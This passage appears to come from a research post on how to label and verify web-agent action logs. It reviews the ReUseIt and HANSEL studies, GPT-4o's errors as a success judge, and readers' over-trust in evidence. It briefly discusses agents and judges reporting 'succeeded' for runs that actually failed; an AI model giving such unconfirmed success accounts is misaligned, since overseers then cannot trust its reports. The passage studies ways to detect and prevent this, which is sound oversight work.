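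Checks designed for one task can take longer to prepare. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted a web task and several variations of it, five times each, and a language model turned the failures into conditions to check before or after particular actions. For six everyday tasks, this took roughly 15 to 53 minutes per task if the attempts ran one after another. That could be worthwhile for an address form that agents fill in every day, but hardly for a page they visit once.

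Such checks also make mistakes. To score their agents, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each run had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's answer and the last three screenshots. A person reviewed 45 of these decisions and agreed with 78%. Of the runs that GPT-4o had judged successful, the reviewer judged about 15% to be failures. GPT-4o is old, and newer models should do better, but a wrong "Succeeded" is arguably worse than the original label because it is an explicit claim about the result.

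### Linking labels to evidence

Readers can catch a wrong outcome more easily if the label links to the screen that supports it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tests this idea with a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer, restores them to the state the agent reached, and highlights the relevant parts. Being selective is useful because only 297 of 1,177 steps (25%) in 96 agent runs contained evidence that a person would need to verify the answer.

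Fourteen people checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that listed source links. Both interfaces included the full log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit a correct one.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the final answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
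| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and reported effort were statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Participants corrected the agent's wrong answers in 19 of 28 cases instead of 17. Confidence rose far more clearly than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether it had carried them out correctly. The same habit lets readers accept a label that names a step's typical purpose instead of its actual one. It also fits the Magentic-UI studies, where Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people cited the mere presence of evidence as a reason to accept wrong answers.

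HANSEL's evidence selection method would need changes before a labeler could use it for action logs. It instructs the model to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages because they don't support the final answer, but these may be what the reader of an action log is looking for. HANSEL also restores a page by repeating the agent's clicks. That is harmless for a search filter, but repeating a click on Save could submit the address again, so a stored screenshot would be safer.

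In Liu and colleagues' user study of nine people, one participant wanted a short summary first, with more detail on demand. Another wanted visible confirmation of what the agent said it had done, and also wanted to know what it had not done. These are individual requests that the study didn't test as designs, but they suit the rewritten labels well. A short label could show the operation and outcome, and a click could open the purpose, its source and the screenshot. When the outcome is unknown, it is useful to include what the agent did not do, as in "Submitted a new address. Unknown: did not reopen the address page."

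Attaching evidence could still make readers too trusting, and existing studies offer no proven remedy, but a few precautions seem sensible. The link should open the site's response, because a screenshot of the completed form looks the same whether or not the site accepts the address. The software should show a check mark only for outcomes it has confirmed independently of the agent's report. Without that confirmation, the label should show "unknown" as prominently as it would show "succeeded".
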